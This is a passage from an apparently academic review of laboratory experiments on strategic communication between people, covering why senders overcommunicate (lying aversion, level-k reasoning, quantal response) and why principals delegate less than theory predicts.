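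But counting true messages can overstate honesty. Matthias Sutter (2009) used Gneezy's setting and found that a significant proportion of senders told the truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it. These senders meant to deceive, but their messages alone would have made them look honest.

Other experimenters removed the receiver. Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi (2013) had subjects roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Lafky and colleagues used a version with two dice, in which subjects were asked to report the lower number and earned 10 points times the number they reported. Someone who cared only about money would always report six and earn 60 points, while honest reports would earn about 25 on average. The 160 subjects in their main treatment earned an average of 50. Of their reports, 28% were true and 58% were the largest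 possible lie.

The remaining 14% were false reports of a number below six, so these subjects gave up money even though they lied. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) explained such partial lies by combining a dislike of lying with a wish not to look like a liar. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) reached the same conclusion from new experiments and a review of earlier ones.

These results show that some people will pay to avoid lying, but senders who are trying to outguess a receiver may be honest for a different reason.

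### One step of reasoning at a time

*Level-k reasoning* can lead even senders with no scruples to send informative messages. Each player assumes that others think one step less than he does, and chooses the best reply to them. Cai and Wang followed a proposal by Vincent Crawford and made the lowest-level players an honest sender and a *credulous receiver*, who takes every message at face value. In most games the lowest-level player chooses at random, but here random messages would be babbling, and receivers would have no reason to listen to them.

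The sender one step above honesty expects the receiver to believe him, so he names the action he wants. At a bias of 4, this means saying "9" in each of the three highest states. A receiver who expects this subtracts the bias where she can, and on hearing "9" she chooses 7, the middle of those three states. The sender two steps above honesty expects her to do this and can do no better than say "9" in every state. He is then babbling, because his message carries no information, and a receiver who realises this always chooses 5.

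To count the subjects at each step of reasoning, Cai and Wang used their 31-round session at this bias, in which each of the 32 subjects was the sender about half the time. They assigned a subject to a type if at least 60% of the subject's choices fitted it, counting a receiver's choice as a fit if it was within one of the type's predicted action.

| Type | Sender's behavior | Senders | Receiver's behavior | Receivers |
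|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Tells the truth | 2 | Chooses the number she hears | 3 |
| Level 1 | Names the action he wants | 8 | Subtracts the bias | 3 |
| Level 2 | Always says "9" | 10 | Always chooses 5 | 11 |
| Sophisticated (best reply to how others actually played) | Says "7" in state 1 and "9" otherwise | 4 | Chooses 2, 3, 3, 4 or 6 as the message rises | 9 |
| Unclassified | | 8 | | 6 |

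The study classified 75% of the senders and 81% of the receivers. Only two senders were consistently honest. The eight who named the action they wanted were trying to mislead, but their messages still revealed a good deal about the state. Much of the overcommunication in this game may therefore come from senders who tried to lie but did it badly.

The mixture of types also explains why payoffs were close to the equilibrium prediction although few people played the equilibrium. A credulous receiver earns the full 110 points when she meets an honest sender. If she meets a sender who names the action he wants, she earns about 63 on average, less than the 71.59 she would get by always choosing 5. Random pairing produced both kinds of match, so the gains and losses partly cancelled.

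Given how receivers actually behaved, a sender who always told the truth could expect about 23 points a round. A sender who named the action he wanted the receiver to take could expect 46, and the best possible strategy would have earned 50. This single step of reasoning brought most of the available gain, but the two honest senders did not take it in 31 rounds. Cai and Wang found this remarkable and asked whether a social motive such as trust was behind it.

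Both of these subjects were also credulous when they played as receivers, one of them in 95% of rounds. Someone who merely dislikes lying has no obvious reason to believe strangers who profit from deceiving him. Their credulity looks more like a failure to think about the other player, or a belief that everyone ought to be honest, though two subjects are weak evidence.

The level-k account fits the overall results well only under a convenient assumption about the unclassified subjects. If they were honest or credulous half the time and chose at random otherwise, the predicted correlation between state and message is 0.388, and the actual correlation in this session was 0.376. If they instead divided their time between level 0 and level 1, the prediction rises to 0.531. Cai and Wang also warn that the higher types are hard to tell apart. A level-2 receiver behaves exactly as in equilibrium,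 and a level-2 sender differs from a sophisticated one only in state 1.

### What senders look at

In level-k reasoning, a sender who expects the receiver to believe him can ask for the action that pays him best without considering her payoffs. To anticipate a suspicious receiver, he has to consider the game from her point of view.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer, in *Pinocchio's Pupil* (2010), tracked senders' eye movements in a game that rewarded exaggeration. Senders again overcommunicated. In an early version of the study, Wang and colleagues reported that senders looked much less at the receiver's payoffs than at their own, and that this pattern was consistent with level-k reasoning. The pattern is hard to reconcile with kindness, since a sender who wanted to spare the receiver a loss would presumably check how much she stood to lose. It is consistent with a dislike of lying, which requires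 no interest in her payoffs.

The eye movements also revealed information about the state. Together with the message, they predicted the true state about twice as often as the equilibrium implies. *Pinocchio's Pupil* estimates that receivers who used both could have earned 16–21% more than they did, or about 60% of the largest possible gain.

That gain is hypothetical, and it might disappear if senders knew that receivers could see where they looked. Hausfeld, Hesler and Goldluecke (2018) warn that in other settings liars may exploit people's faith in eye movements. They report that senders' pupils also held information about their intentions. But pupils widen with arousal as well as with mental effort, so a wide pupil could come from discomfort at lying or from the effort of planning the lie.

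### Choosing with error

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's *quantal response equilibrium* starts from a different idea. Players have correct beliefs about each other, including how often the other will make each mistake, but they do not always choose the best option. In the version Cai and Wang used, the probability that a sender in state s sends message m is

P(m | s) = exp(λ·u(m, s)) / Σ exp(λ·u(m′, s))

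Here u(m, s) is his expected payoff from the message, and the sum covers every message he could send. Receivers choose actions by the same rule. When λ is zero, choices are random. As λ rises, players make fewer errors, and the errors that reduce their payoffs most become rare first.

Players' errors can keep messages informative when an equilibrium without errors would make them worthless. Suppose receivers tend to choose higher actions after higher numbers. A sender in state 9 then does well to say "9", but a sender in state 1 who says it may get an action far above the 5 he wants. Senders in state 1 therefore say "9" less often, which gives receivers a reason to keep responding to the number. Players who never erred would exploit this connection until it disappeared, but much of it may survive when players sometimes err.

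Cai and Wang fitted λ to their session with a bias of 4. The fitted model gives a correlation between state and action of 0.180, against an actual 0.183, and its average payoff for receivers is within a point of the real one. It is less accurate for senders, who earned about 37 points a round against a predicted 24. The worst outcome for a sender, an action of 1 in state 9, is worth −214 points. Cai and Wang suggest that real subjects made very bad mistakes less often than the model predicts.

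A good fit does not show what the errors are. McKelvey and Palfrey's approach allows for both slips and momentary changes in taste, and the single parameter λ covers both. In the model, telling the truth on principle counts as a mistake if it loses the sender money.

Cai and Wang's calculation also starts with truthful senders and lets each side adjust to the other. When they started with random messages instead, it settled on babbling. Like the level-k model, this method shows how the effects of honesty can persist among imperfect players, but it does not explain why anyone was honest to begin with.

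### An experiment that asked senders for their reasons

Lafky and colleagues tried to measure the motives directly. They recruited 240 undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and gave each three tasks, the last of which was the dice report described above. In the first task, the sender saw a color, which was equally likely to be Blue or Green. He could say "Blue", "Green" or "either Blue or Green". The receiver then chose X, Y or Z, and her choice and the color determined both players' earnings.

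| Receiver's choice | Sender earns if Blue | Receiver earns if Blue | Sender earns if Green | Receiver earns if Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the receiver could tell the colors apart, she would choose Y when the color was Green and leave the sender with 10. He would do better to claim Blue and get 30. In the only equilibrium outcome, therefore, messages reveal nothing and she always chooses Z, which pays both of them 50.

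If a selfish sender expects the receiver to take him literally, his most profitable message can be a true one. When the color is Green, he expects to earn 10 by saying "Green", 30 by saying "Blue" and 50 by saying "either", which would lead her to choose Z. But "either" also reveals that the color is Green, because he would say "Blue" if it were Blue.

In the main treatment, 160 subjects did this task in teams of two. Before choosing a message, each member of a sending team wrote down how he expected the receivers to respond to every message, which message he recommended, and why. The teammates read each other's answers and then chose separately, and the computer sent one of their two messages. Because the teammate's choice might be the one sent, each member had an incentive to give his real reasons. The other 80 subjects did the same tasks alone, without the written exchange.

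Receivers in the team treatment earned 57.56 points on average, significantly more than the 50 points predicted in equilibrium. Senders said "Blue" 93% of the time when the color was Blue. When it was Green, they said "either" 53% of the time, "Blue" 43% and "Green" only 4%. As a result, 92% of the "either" messages were sent when the color was Green.

Only 7% of the senders' stated expectations matched the equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the message. The most common expectation, at 42%, was that the receiver would take every message literally. Senders chose the most profitable message, given their expectations, 85% of the time. Only 6% of all messages were both true and expected by the sender to pay less than another message. Research assistants who classified the senders' written explanations found a concern with payoffs in 95% of them and a desire to be truthful for its own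 sake in 6%.

Lafky and colleagues also tested whether senders were honest out of kindness to the receiver. If so, they should have been honest more often when the receiver's pay was at stake. Subjects knew in each round whether that round would count towards their opponent's pay, but not whether it would count towards their own. Senders sent true messages in 81% of the rounds that counted for the receiver and 79% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

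If dislike of lying caused the overcommunication, people who reported the dice honestly should also have been more honest senders. In averages over groups of subjects, 89% of their messages were true, compared with 75% for the other subjects. Exact true messages and the message "either", which avoids a lie without being fully open, were each about 7 percentage points more common among the honest reporters, but only the difference for "either" was statistically significant. For individual senders, Lafky and colleagues found no significant relation between honesty about the dice and honesty in messages in the data as a whole, and they concluded that strategic thinking was the main cause of overcommunication.

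The individual comparison is too imprecise to be strong evidence. Senders who were always truthful about the color were an estimated 25 percentage points more likely to be truthful about the dice than those who never were. With only 78 senders, the margin of error was nearly 30 points either way, so the data are compatible with either no relation or a strong one. Among subjects who played alone, the estimate had the opposite sign and was even less precise.

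The second task also supports the verdict less than the first does. Each player chose heads or tails, and the sender won if the choices matched, while the receiver won if they differed. Before choosing, the sender announced what he would choose. In 34% of cases, senders announced their choice truthfully even though their own expectations implied that they could have done better. Only 8% of the written explanations mentioned a desire for honesty, so carelessness may explain many of these cases, but scruples could explain some.

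A further doubt is that the team treatment, designed to reveal people's reasons, seems to have made them less honest. When the color was Green, 32% of subjects who played alone said so outright, compared with 4% of those in teams, and only 16% claimed it was Blue, compared with 43%. Lafky and colleagues consider the difference limited because it raised receivers' average payoff only moderately, to 63.58. Having to justify a choice to a teammate may draw attention to money, or two people may find the profitable lie more easily than one. Nobody asked the solitary players what they expected, so it is unclear whether they believed they were giving up money by being honest.

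### What depends on the answer

Senders probably have both motives. In the dice reports, even people who mostly lied showed a dislike of lying, and senders' stated expectations show that they thought much of their apparent honesty was profitable. Daniel Wood (2016) estimated the two motives together in an experiment on vague language and also found that limited reasoning mattered more than honesty. Their relative importance may depend on the stakes and the wording of the messages. Lafky and colleagues accept that kindness might matter more with larger payoffs.

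Learning would affect the two motives differently. A sender who names the action he wants because he thinks receivers are gullible should change his message once he learns, from experience or from an adviser who explains the game, that they subtract the bias. A sender who dislikes lying would have no such reason to become less honest, although he might still look for a true statement that misleads. A receiver who suspects this can ask for an exact answer, because a vague one lets the sender hide the truth without lying. This is less useful with a sender who is willing to give a precise false number.

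The distinction also affects whether a principal should delegate. Dessein's case for delegation depends on how much information is lost when a biased agent only gives advice. Kartik found that when the lying cost is not too small, asking for advice can be better than full delegation however large the conflict of interest. A principal may therefore be right to keep the decision if her agent is strongly averse to lying. If he gives her good information only because he has not yet worked out how to mislead her, she may lose it once he does.

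## Does the extra information survive experience, free language and rival senders?

Practice alone did not remove overcommunication in Cai and Wang's game, where subjects learned little in 31 rounds. In later experiments, overcommunication increased when senders could write in their own words or had to plan all their messages in advance. Earlier experience could push communication above or below the benchmark. When two senders competed and the receiver did not know what either wanted, communication broke down over time.

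### What people are used to

People may overcommunicate in the laboratory because honesty and trust usually work well outside it. In *Habitual communication*, Ioannidis (2024) tested whether such habits carry over from one game to another. His subjects played 30 rounds with either shared or conflicting interests, and then he changed the game.

The 256 participants, drawn from the University of Amsterdam's subject pool, played a game much like Hsieh and Wang's, in which states, messages and actions all run from 1 to 5. In the first 30 rounds, half of them played with a bias of 0.2, which is small enough for complete honesty to be an equilibrium, and the rest with a bias of 2, where babbling is the only equilibrium. Everyone then played with a bias of 1, where the most informative equilibrium reveals only whether the state is 1. Some groups did so in all of the last 30 rounds, and others in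 only 10 of them, scattered among 20 rounds at their original bias.

The table gives the correlation between state and action in each group's first ten rounds at the new bias. The benchmark is 0.65.

| Earlier rounds | New bias | First five rounds | Next five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interests | Rare | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Conflict | Rare | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Shared interests | Every round | 0.73 | 0.56 |
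| Conflict | Every round | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Past experience made a large and statistically significant difference when the new game was rare, and the difference lasted through all ten rounds. When subjects played the new game every round, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence that these groups were above or below the benchmark is a little weaker. Each row covers eight groups of about eight people. In the first row, all eight groups were above 0.65 at first and six were above it later. In the second row, six were below it at first and seven later. Six out of eight could easily happen by chance, although all four departures from the benchmark were significant in a regression on individual choices. The benchmark also assumes that a receiver who knows only that the state is above 1 chooses 3 and 4 equally often. If she always chose 4, she would earn just as much and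 the correlation would be 0.71. The first row is above that figure too, and the second is below it.

In the first 30 rounds, at a bias of 2, the correlation was 0.39, although the only equilibrium allows none. Subjects for whom the new game was rare then communicated at about the same level at a bias of 1, where equilibrium allows more. They now revealed too little largely because they had not adjusted to the new game, not because conflict had stopped them from overcommunicating.

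Ioannidis found that 112 of the 256 subjects kept the strategy they had settled on earlier. Of these, 50 took less time over their decisions after the bias changed and 62 took more. He infers that those who sped up had not noticed the change, while those who slowed down had noticed but kept their strategy anyway. The change was easy to miss because he also varied the bias slightly in every round, so that a sudden switch would not hint that subjects ought to behave differently. Keeping the same strategy can also be sensible, since a receiver who expects the sender to stay honest should go on believing him.

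The effect did not appear among those who played the new game every round, as it should have if the early rounds had made people more or less averse to lying. This counts against a change in preferences. But the experiment does not show that habits from ordinary life cause overcommunication, since nobody varied what subjects were used to outside the laboratory. Michèle Belot and Jeroen van de Ven (2019) had found no carry-over when they reversed the incentive to lie halfway through a game of 12 to 14 rounds, perhaps because habits take longer to form. In a registration also titled *Habitual communication*, Ioannidis (2026) planned a rerun with 320 subjects.

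### Messages in the sender's own words

Most of these experiments require the sender to choose a number, which may cause some of the overcommunication. A sender can say "above a certain point" in ordinary language but not with a single number. Minozzi and Woon, whose 2025 article also reports a new experiment, therefore expected less overcommunication from senders who could write freely.

Seventy-four people in Pittsburgh took part, most of them undergraduates. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100. The receiver wanted an action equal to the state, while the sender wanted one that exceeded it by a fixed bias, which was 80 in the first 15 rounds and 40 in the last 15. Each player lost one point for every unit between the action and their preferred action. Senders picked a number on a slider in three sessions and typed into an empty text box in the other three. At a bias of 80, the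 only equilibrium is babbling, and the receiver should always choose 0. At a bias of 40, the sender can reveal whether the state is below −80, and the receiver should choose −90 if it is and 10 if it isn't.

Across both biases, the correlation between state and action was 0.47 with the slider and 0.64 with text, compared with about 0.37 in the most informative equilibrium. Overcommunication therefore did not depend on numeric messages, which seem to have reduced it.

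Receivers gained less than these correlations suggest. They missed the state by an average of 43.6 points with the slider and 39.0 with text, compared with about 45.5 under equilibrium play. With the slider, they did only slightly better than the theory predicts.

Minozzi and Woon avoided a simple test to compare the slider and text conditions, because the same few people produced many of the observations. In a statistical model that allows for this, text moved receivers significantly further from their equilibrium actions at a bias of 80, but not at 40. Decisions were closer to the state at a bias of 40, by about 13 points with the slider and 17 with text. The usual effect of bias therefore persisted with free language, although practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone played at the smaller bias second.

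Senders also rarely used intervals in their typed messages. About 72% of the messages named an exact state or action. Only 4% gave a range, although the theory predicts such messages and senders were now free to type them. Another 13% were vague, such as "a medium positive number", and 11% contained nothing relevant, such as a remark about rainy days. Some senders appealed to fairness (16%) or honesty (11%), including one who wrote, "Your target is 75, but can you put 90 cause I'm honest, pleaseeee".

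Numbers that senders typed followed the state more closely than numbers chosen on a slider. At a bias of 80, a state 10 points higher raised the typed number by 6.3 on average and the slider number by only 1.6. At a bias of 40, the increases were 8.7 and 6.3. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of text, because senders who typed a number had chosen to be exact, while those with a slider had to give a number.

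Writing freely helped senders more than receivers. At a bias of 80, text raised the sender's payoff for a round by about $1.16 and the receiver's by about $0.14, though the receiver's gain may be due to chance. Part of the gain came from avoiding actions that were bad for both players. For instance, if the receiver chooses an action below the state, both players would be better off with a higher one. At this bias, text raised the share of actions between the two players' ideal points by about 17 percentage points.

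Minozzi and Woon take the difference between text and numbers as support for explanations based on limited reasoning, because a dislike of lying should be the same in any medium. But people may find it harder to write a lie in their own words than to move a slider, in which case text would itself increase the dislike of lying. Minozzi and Woon allow that this dislike might depend on the medium, though they had expected lying to be harder with numbers.

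### Planning every message in advance

A sender who names the action he wants has not thought about how receivers will discount his message. In *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game*, Minozzi and Woon (2018) tried to make subjects think this through by using the strategy method, in which players decide before each round what they will do in every possible case.

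They made a whole strategy easy to state by giving the sender only two messages, "High" and "Low". Of the 92 subjects, 48 played in the usual order, with the sender seeing the state before choosing a message. For the other 44, the sender first chose a cut between −100 and 100, and the computer then sent "Low" if the state was below the cut and "High" otherwise. The receiver chose one action for each message, also in advance. Everyone played 30 rounds with a bias of 30, then 30 with a bias of 60. In the most informative equilibrium at the smaller bias, the sender puts the cut at −60 and the receiver chooses −80 or 20. At the larger bias, babbling is the only equilibrium.

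Planning moved senders away from equilibrium. At the smaller bias, they put the cut not far from 0 on average, so that "High" meant a positive number and "Low" a negative one. This was not the best reply to real receivers either. Receivers who played in the usual order chose about −49 after "Low" and 44 after "High", and receivers who planned chose nearly the same actions. A sender exactly at his best cut c wants the action c + 30, and this must lie halfway between the two actions he can get:

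c = (−49 + 44)/2 − 30 = −32.5

Senders who saw the state first behaved as if their cut were close to this value.

At this bias, 77% of messages matched the equilibrium in the usual order and 72% did with planning. These figures are weak evidence that senders followed the equilibrium, because a sender who honestly said "High" for positive numbers and "Low" for negative ones would match it 70% of the time. The two rules differ only for states between −60 and 0.

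The receivers' decisions show the effect of planning more clearly. The table gives the average distance between action and state.

| Bias | Equilibrium | Usual order | Planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34 | 39.9 | 33.6 |
| 60 | 50 | 48.8 | 36.8 |

In the usual order, senders revealed more than equilibrium predicts, but receivers still did worse than in equilibrium at the smaller bias and about as well at the larger one. With planning, receivers' decisions at the larger bias were far more accurate than any equilibrium allows. Receivers earned significantly more with planning, and senders earned no less.

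Minozzi and Woon conclude that failing to imagine the other player's response is probably not what causes overcommunication. They suggest that senders fall back on a simple rule because a rule for every case is harder to work out than a single message. Their result also casts some doubt on level-k reasoning, if that reasoning depends on imagining such responses. However, both players planned at once, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect on senders from the effect on receivers. A sender who plans also has no particular state in front of him, so he may think about how accurate decisions will be on average, which benefits him too, instead of about the one case in which a lie would help him.

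### Two senders on one scale

If a receiver knows how much each of her two advisers exaggerates, she can correct both reports and check one against the other. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, the receiver did not know this. Two senders, each with private information about his own preferences, simultaneously sent messages about a state on a long numerical scale.

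Suppose one sender reports 60 and the other 20. If the receiver knew that the first always added 40 and the second was honest, she would choose 20. But if she knows neither bias, the state may equally be 60, with the second sender under-reporting it. In the theory behind the experiment, *jamming* means that a sender who dislikes his rival's honest report contradicts it, leaving the receiver unsure which of them to believe.

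The senders overcommunicated by exaggerating, as single senders do, but they exaggerated more over the rounds, and communication broke down. Minozzi and Woon found that level-k reasoning and learning from opponents' behavior only partly explained this. Senders seemed to know that they had to exaggerate, but they did so less than was in their interest and responded too weakly to their private information and their opponents' past behavior.

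### Two senders on two questions

Rival senders can also make a receiver better informed. Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two biased senders may reveal everything if the decision has more than one dimension, because each can be honest about a different part of it. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) built small games around this idea in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*. The state has two dimensions, left or right and up or down, so there are four equally likely states. The receiver chooses among four actions, one matching each state. Both senders see the state and simultaneously recommend an action.

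In one version, the players rank the actions as follows when the state is left and down.

| Rank | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right, up | Right, down | Left, down |
| 2 | Left, down | Left, down | Left, up |
| 3 | Left, up | Right, up | Right, down |
| 4 | Right, down | Left, up | Right, up |

Both senders would like the receiver to choose something other than her own favourite. They still have reason to tell the truth if she listens to sender 1 only about left or right and to sender 2 only about up or down. If sender 2 truthfully reports "down", sender 1 can get either left-down, his second choice, or right-down, his last, so he truthfully reports "left". Given that report, sender 2 can get left-down or left-up, and he prefers left-down, so he is honest too. Neither can get his first choice, because that would mean changing the part of the decision that depends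 on the other's report.

Lai and colleagues ran two games with one sender and six with two. Each two-sender game has an equilibrium that reveals the state completely. Receivers generally identified the state more often with two senders than with one. Many senders behaved as the theory predicts, telling the truth about their own dimension and recommending at random on the other, and receivers learned which part of each recommendation to follow. Senders followed this pattern most reliably when their agreement with the receiver about their own dimension did not depend on what the other sender did.

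When each sender could speak only about his own dimension, senders told the truth significantly more often than when messages were unrestricted, and receivers almost always followed both recommendations.

Removing one of the four states made matters worse again. Two recommendations could now together indicate a state that did not exist, so the receiver knew that a sender had lied but not which one. The honest equilibrium survives only if she responds to such contradictions in a way that makes lying unprofitable, and receivers in the experiment did not respond that way.

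The equilibrium in these games already allows full honesty, so more information does not count as overcommunication. The experiment shows that rival senders can help a receiver when their interests give them reason to be honest. The unravelling on a single scale happened where senders had much less reason to be honest.

At least three differences in design could explain the contrast. Lai and colleagues used two dimensions, so the receiver could give each sender a separate question. She also knew what both senders wanted. And because each question had only two answers, a sender could lie but could not exaggerate a little more each round. Only the last difference resembles something they varied, when they restricted the messages.

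Vespa and Wilson (2015) also tested Battaglini's theory by having biased experts advise on several issues at once, but with many more possible states. According to Lai and colleagues, full revelation was possible, but senders usually revealed only part of what they knew. Senders exaggerated, and receivers used various rules of thumb. Adding a second issue is therefore not enough to stop senders from exaggerating when there are many possible states.

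### What the comparisons establish

Direct comparisons with the payoffs held fixed show that free text and planning both moved communication further from equilibrium. The effect of earlier experience was also tested directly, but only for habits formed in the laboratory. In that experiment, overcommunication had disappeared by the second five rounds among subjects who always played at a bias of 1, whatever they had been used to. It had not disappeared in the 30 rounds at a bias of 2, so regular play removes it in some games but not others.

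The breakdown between rival senders is an observed trend, but its cause is inferred. Private biases are a plausible cause, because a receiver cannot correct for an exaggeration whose size she does not know. However, the experiments with rivals differ in too many respects to separate the effect of private biases from that of having both senders answer the same question on a long scale.

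## Do principals delegate less than theory says they should?

Principals in the laboratory delegate less often than they would in equilibrium. This happens both when the agent already has the information and when he has to work to get it, but it is clear only in the second case that principals lose money by keeping the decision. When the agent is already informed, his advice may reveal enough to make keeping authority reasonable. But an agent who has to work for the information tends to make less effort when the principal can overrule him, and in the main experiment effort fell even further than theory predicts.

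### When the agent already knows

Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, gave subjects the choice that Dessein analysed. An uninformed principal could either delegate fully to an informed agent or make the decision herself after hearing the agent's cheap talk. In one game, delegation was worse for the principal than keeping the decision, whether the agent told the truth or babbled. In the other, babbling was the only equilibrium if she kept the decision, and delegation was better for her.

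A principal can trust an agent to tell the truth but not to make the decision. The payoffs below show how this can happen, though they are illustrative and not taken from Lai and Lim. The state is equally likely to be low or high, and each cell lists the principal's payoff first and the agent's second.

| Game | State | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk is better | Low | 10, 8 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 |
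| Talk is better | High | 0, 0 | 10, 8 | 2, 10 |
| Delegation is better | Low | 10, 0 | 8, 10 | 0, 5 |
| Delegation is better | High | 0, 0 | 4, 5 | 10, 10 |

In the game where talk is better than delegation, the agent always prefers action C, but the principal will never choose it. His advice can only affect whether she chooses A or B, and they agree about that, so he tells the truth and she earns 10. If he decides, he chooses C and she earns 2. Even choosing between A and B without advice would earn her 5 on average.

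In the game where delegation is better, an agent who knows the state is low wants to hide this from the principal, because she would choose A and leave him with nothing. He would claim the state is high, so she cannot believe any agent who says so. Without reliable information, she chooses B and earns 6 on average. If she lets the agent decide, he chooses B in the low state and C in the high state, and she earns 9 on average.

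In Lai and Lim's experiment, principals almost always kept the decision when communication was better than delegation, and the agents told them the truth. When delegation was better, significantly more principals delegated than kept the decision, but a non-negligible fraction still kept it. Some agents in that game also sent informative messages, although in equilibrium their messages should have been uninformative.

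Principals could therefore mostly tell which arrangement suited which game. The experiment is less informative about how delegation changes as the conflict of interest grows, because the two games had different payoffs and sets of actions, as Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out.

Lai and Lim explain the under-delegation with level-k reasoning. A principal keeps the decision because she expects the agent to be less than fully strategic and to give her some information. In the illustrative game, a principal who thinks the agent will be completely honest expects to earn 10 by keeping the decision and 9 by delegating, so she keeps it. A principal who thinks one step further realises that an agent who expects to be believed will say "high" in both states, so she delegates.

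Some agents did reveal information, so the principals' more trusting expectation was reasonable, but keeping the decision did not necessarily earn them more. Suppose that in the illustrative game some agents always tell the truth and the rest always say "high". Then over four-fifths of the agents must be honest for keeping the decision to earn more than delegating it, even if the principal responds perfectly to this mixture. Lai and Lim's result is therefore good evidence that principals delegate less than they would in equilibrium, and weaker evidence that they misjudged the agents they faced.

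### When the agent has to find out

In many organisations the agent knows little more than the principal at first and has to spend time and effort to learn which option is best. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). A principal and an agent have to choose one of several projects that look identical until investigated, and both can investigate. The person with the decision right chooses their own favourite if they learn which project is which, but does best to follow the other's recommendation if they learn nothing.

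In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent without authority wastes his effort whenever the principal also finds the answer. If she gives him the decision, his effort is worth more to him and he investigates more. She can then investigate less, but she has to accept his favourite project whenever he finds it. Delegation helps the principal here by giving the agent a reason to learn more, whereas in Dessein's model it helps by stopping him from distorting what he already knows.

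Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, turned this model into a card game. In the four main treatments, 290 subjects played it, most of them students in Zurich. Each principal and agent saw 36 cards on a screen. One was face up and paid both players 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and the other 33 paid nothing. A random face-down card was worth about 2 points on average, so a player who knew nothing about those cards was better off choosing the face-up card.

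The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose the card or give it irrevocably to the agent. Each player then privately chose a level of effort from 0 to 100, which was the percentage chance of learning what all the cards were worth. An effort of 20 cost 1 point, 50 cost 6.25 and 100 cost 25. The player without the decision right (the subordinate) recommended a card, and the other player chose one. Subjects kept their roles for ten rounds and met a randomly chosen partner each round. They had already played seven rounds alone to get used to the cost of effort.

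Let p be the principal's chance of learning the cards, q the agent's chance, and v the points she gets from his favourite card. Her own favourite pays her 40. If she keeps the decision, her expected earnings are

10 + 30p + (1 − p)q(v − 10) − 25p²

She gets her favourite card whenever she is informed, and the agent's favourite when only he is. If she delegates, she gets his favourite whenever he is informed, and her own only when he is not:

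10 + q(v − 10) + 30(1 − q)p − 25p²

An agent without authority does best to choose effort q = 0.6(1 − p), where p is the effort he expects from the principal, so he should do less when he expects her to do more. Suppose his favourite card pays her 35 points and hers pays him 20. If she keeps the decision, the equilibrium efforts are 45 for her and 35 for him. If she delegates, her effort falls to 25 and his rises to 55. Delegating raises her expected earnings from 23.3 to 25.6 points, because the information he gains and the effort she saves are worth more than the 5 points she loses when he picks his card instead of hers.

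The treatments differed only in how much each player earned from the other's favourite.

| Treatment | Agent's favourite pays principal | Principal's favourite pays agent | Principal's predicted earnings if she keeps the decision | If she delegates | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOW | 20 | 35 | 20.1 | 17.2 | 0% | 16.3% |
| LOW | 20 | 20 | 20.1 | 17.3 | 0% | 13.9% |
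| HIGH | 35 | 35 | 23.3 | 24.0 | 100% | 35.5% |
| PHIGH | 35 | 20 | 23.3 | 25.6 | 100% | 42.7% |

Principals delegated more often when the agent's preferred option was also good for them, which is the direction theory predicts. They came much closer to the prediction when they should have kept the decision than when they should have delegated it. In the two treatments with a sharp conflict of interest, the few who delegated seem to have been trying it out, since 67% of them took the decision back in the next round. In PHIGH, where the case for delegation was strongest, 40% of principals never delegated.

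### What keeping the decision cost

Principals in HIGH earned an average of 24.9 points a round when they delegated and 19.1 when they did not, a much larger difference than the predicted gain of 0.7 points, or 3%. In PHIGH, the averages were 26.6 and 18.4. If the gain in HIGH had been as small as predicted, principals who kept the decision would have lost almost nothing, and a low rate of delegation would hardly be worth explaining.

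Agents in PHIGH also earned more when the principal delegated (18.1 points against 15.9), so the two players together earned about 30% more. In HIGH, agents earned slightly less when the principal delegated (20.1 against 21.0), so only the principal gained.

The gap was wider than predicted because the decision right affected effort more than the theory implies. Fehr and colleagues compare average effort with the equilibrium prediction in their online appendix.

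| Treatment | Principal with the decision | Agent without it | Agent with the decision | Principal without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOW | 55.7 (55) | 22.8 (25) | 68.1 (45) | 16.5 (35) |
| LOW | 66.1 (55) | 14.3 (25) | 68.3 (55) | 16.2 (25) |
| HIGH | 48.2 (45) | 26.5 (35) | 58.7 (45) | 19.6 (35) |
| PHIGH | 58.2 (45) | 17.3 (35) | 65.1 (55) | 20.7 (25) |

In every treatment, the player who held the decision right worked harder than predicted and the other player worked less hard than predicted, although the smallest of these differences could be due to chance. In the PHIGH treatment, a principal who kept the decision right got about half the predicted effort from her agent and spent more on her own effort than predicted. If she delegated, her agent worked harder than predicted.

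Subordinates chose zero effort at least a quarter of the time in every treatment, and agents in that role did so about half the time in LOW and PHIGH. Raising effort from 0 to 5 cost only 0.06 points, so a subordinate who wanted to earn as much as possible would choose zero only if practically certain that the other player would learn the cards. But some subordinates worked harder than was profitable, and subordinates' average effort was close to the best reply to what they expected of the other player. They expected that player to work very hard, which gave them a reason to do less.

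Agents might have been punishing principals who refused to delegate. To check this, Fehr and colleagues ran a version of HIGH in which the computer tossed a coin to decide who made the decision, so agents had nobody to blame. Agents' effort was not significantly different from their effort in the original HIGH.

Overcommunication by informed agents makes keeping the decision more attractive to principals. It cannot explain why principals kept the decision in the card game, where the agents' departures from equilibrium made keeping it less attractive. Informed agents recommended their own favourite card over 92% of the time, and uninformed principals followed the recommendation in 94% of cases, much as the theory predicts.

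### Did the principals know what they were giving up?

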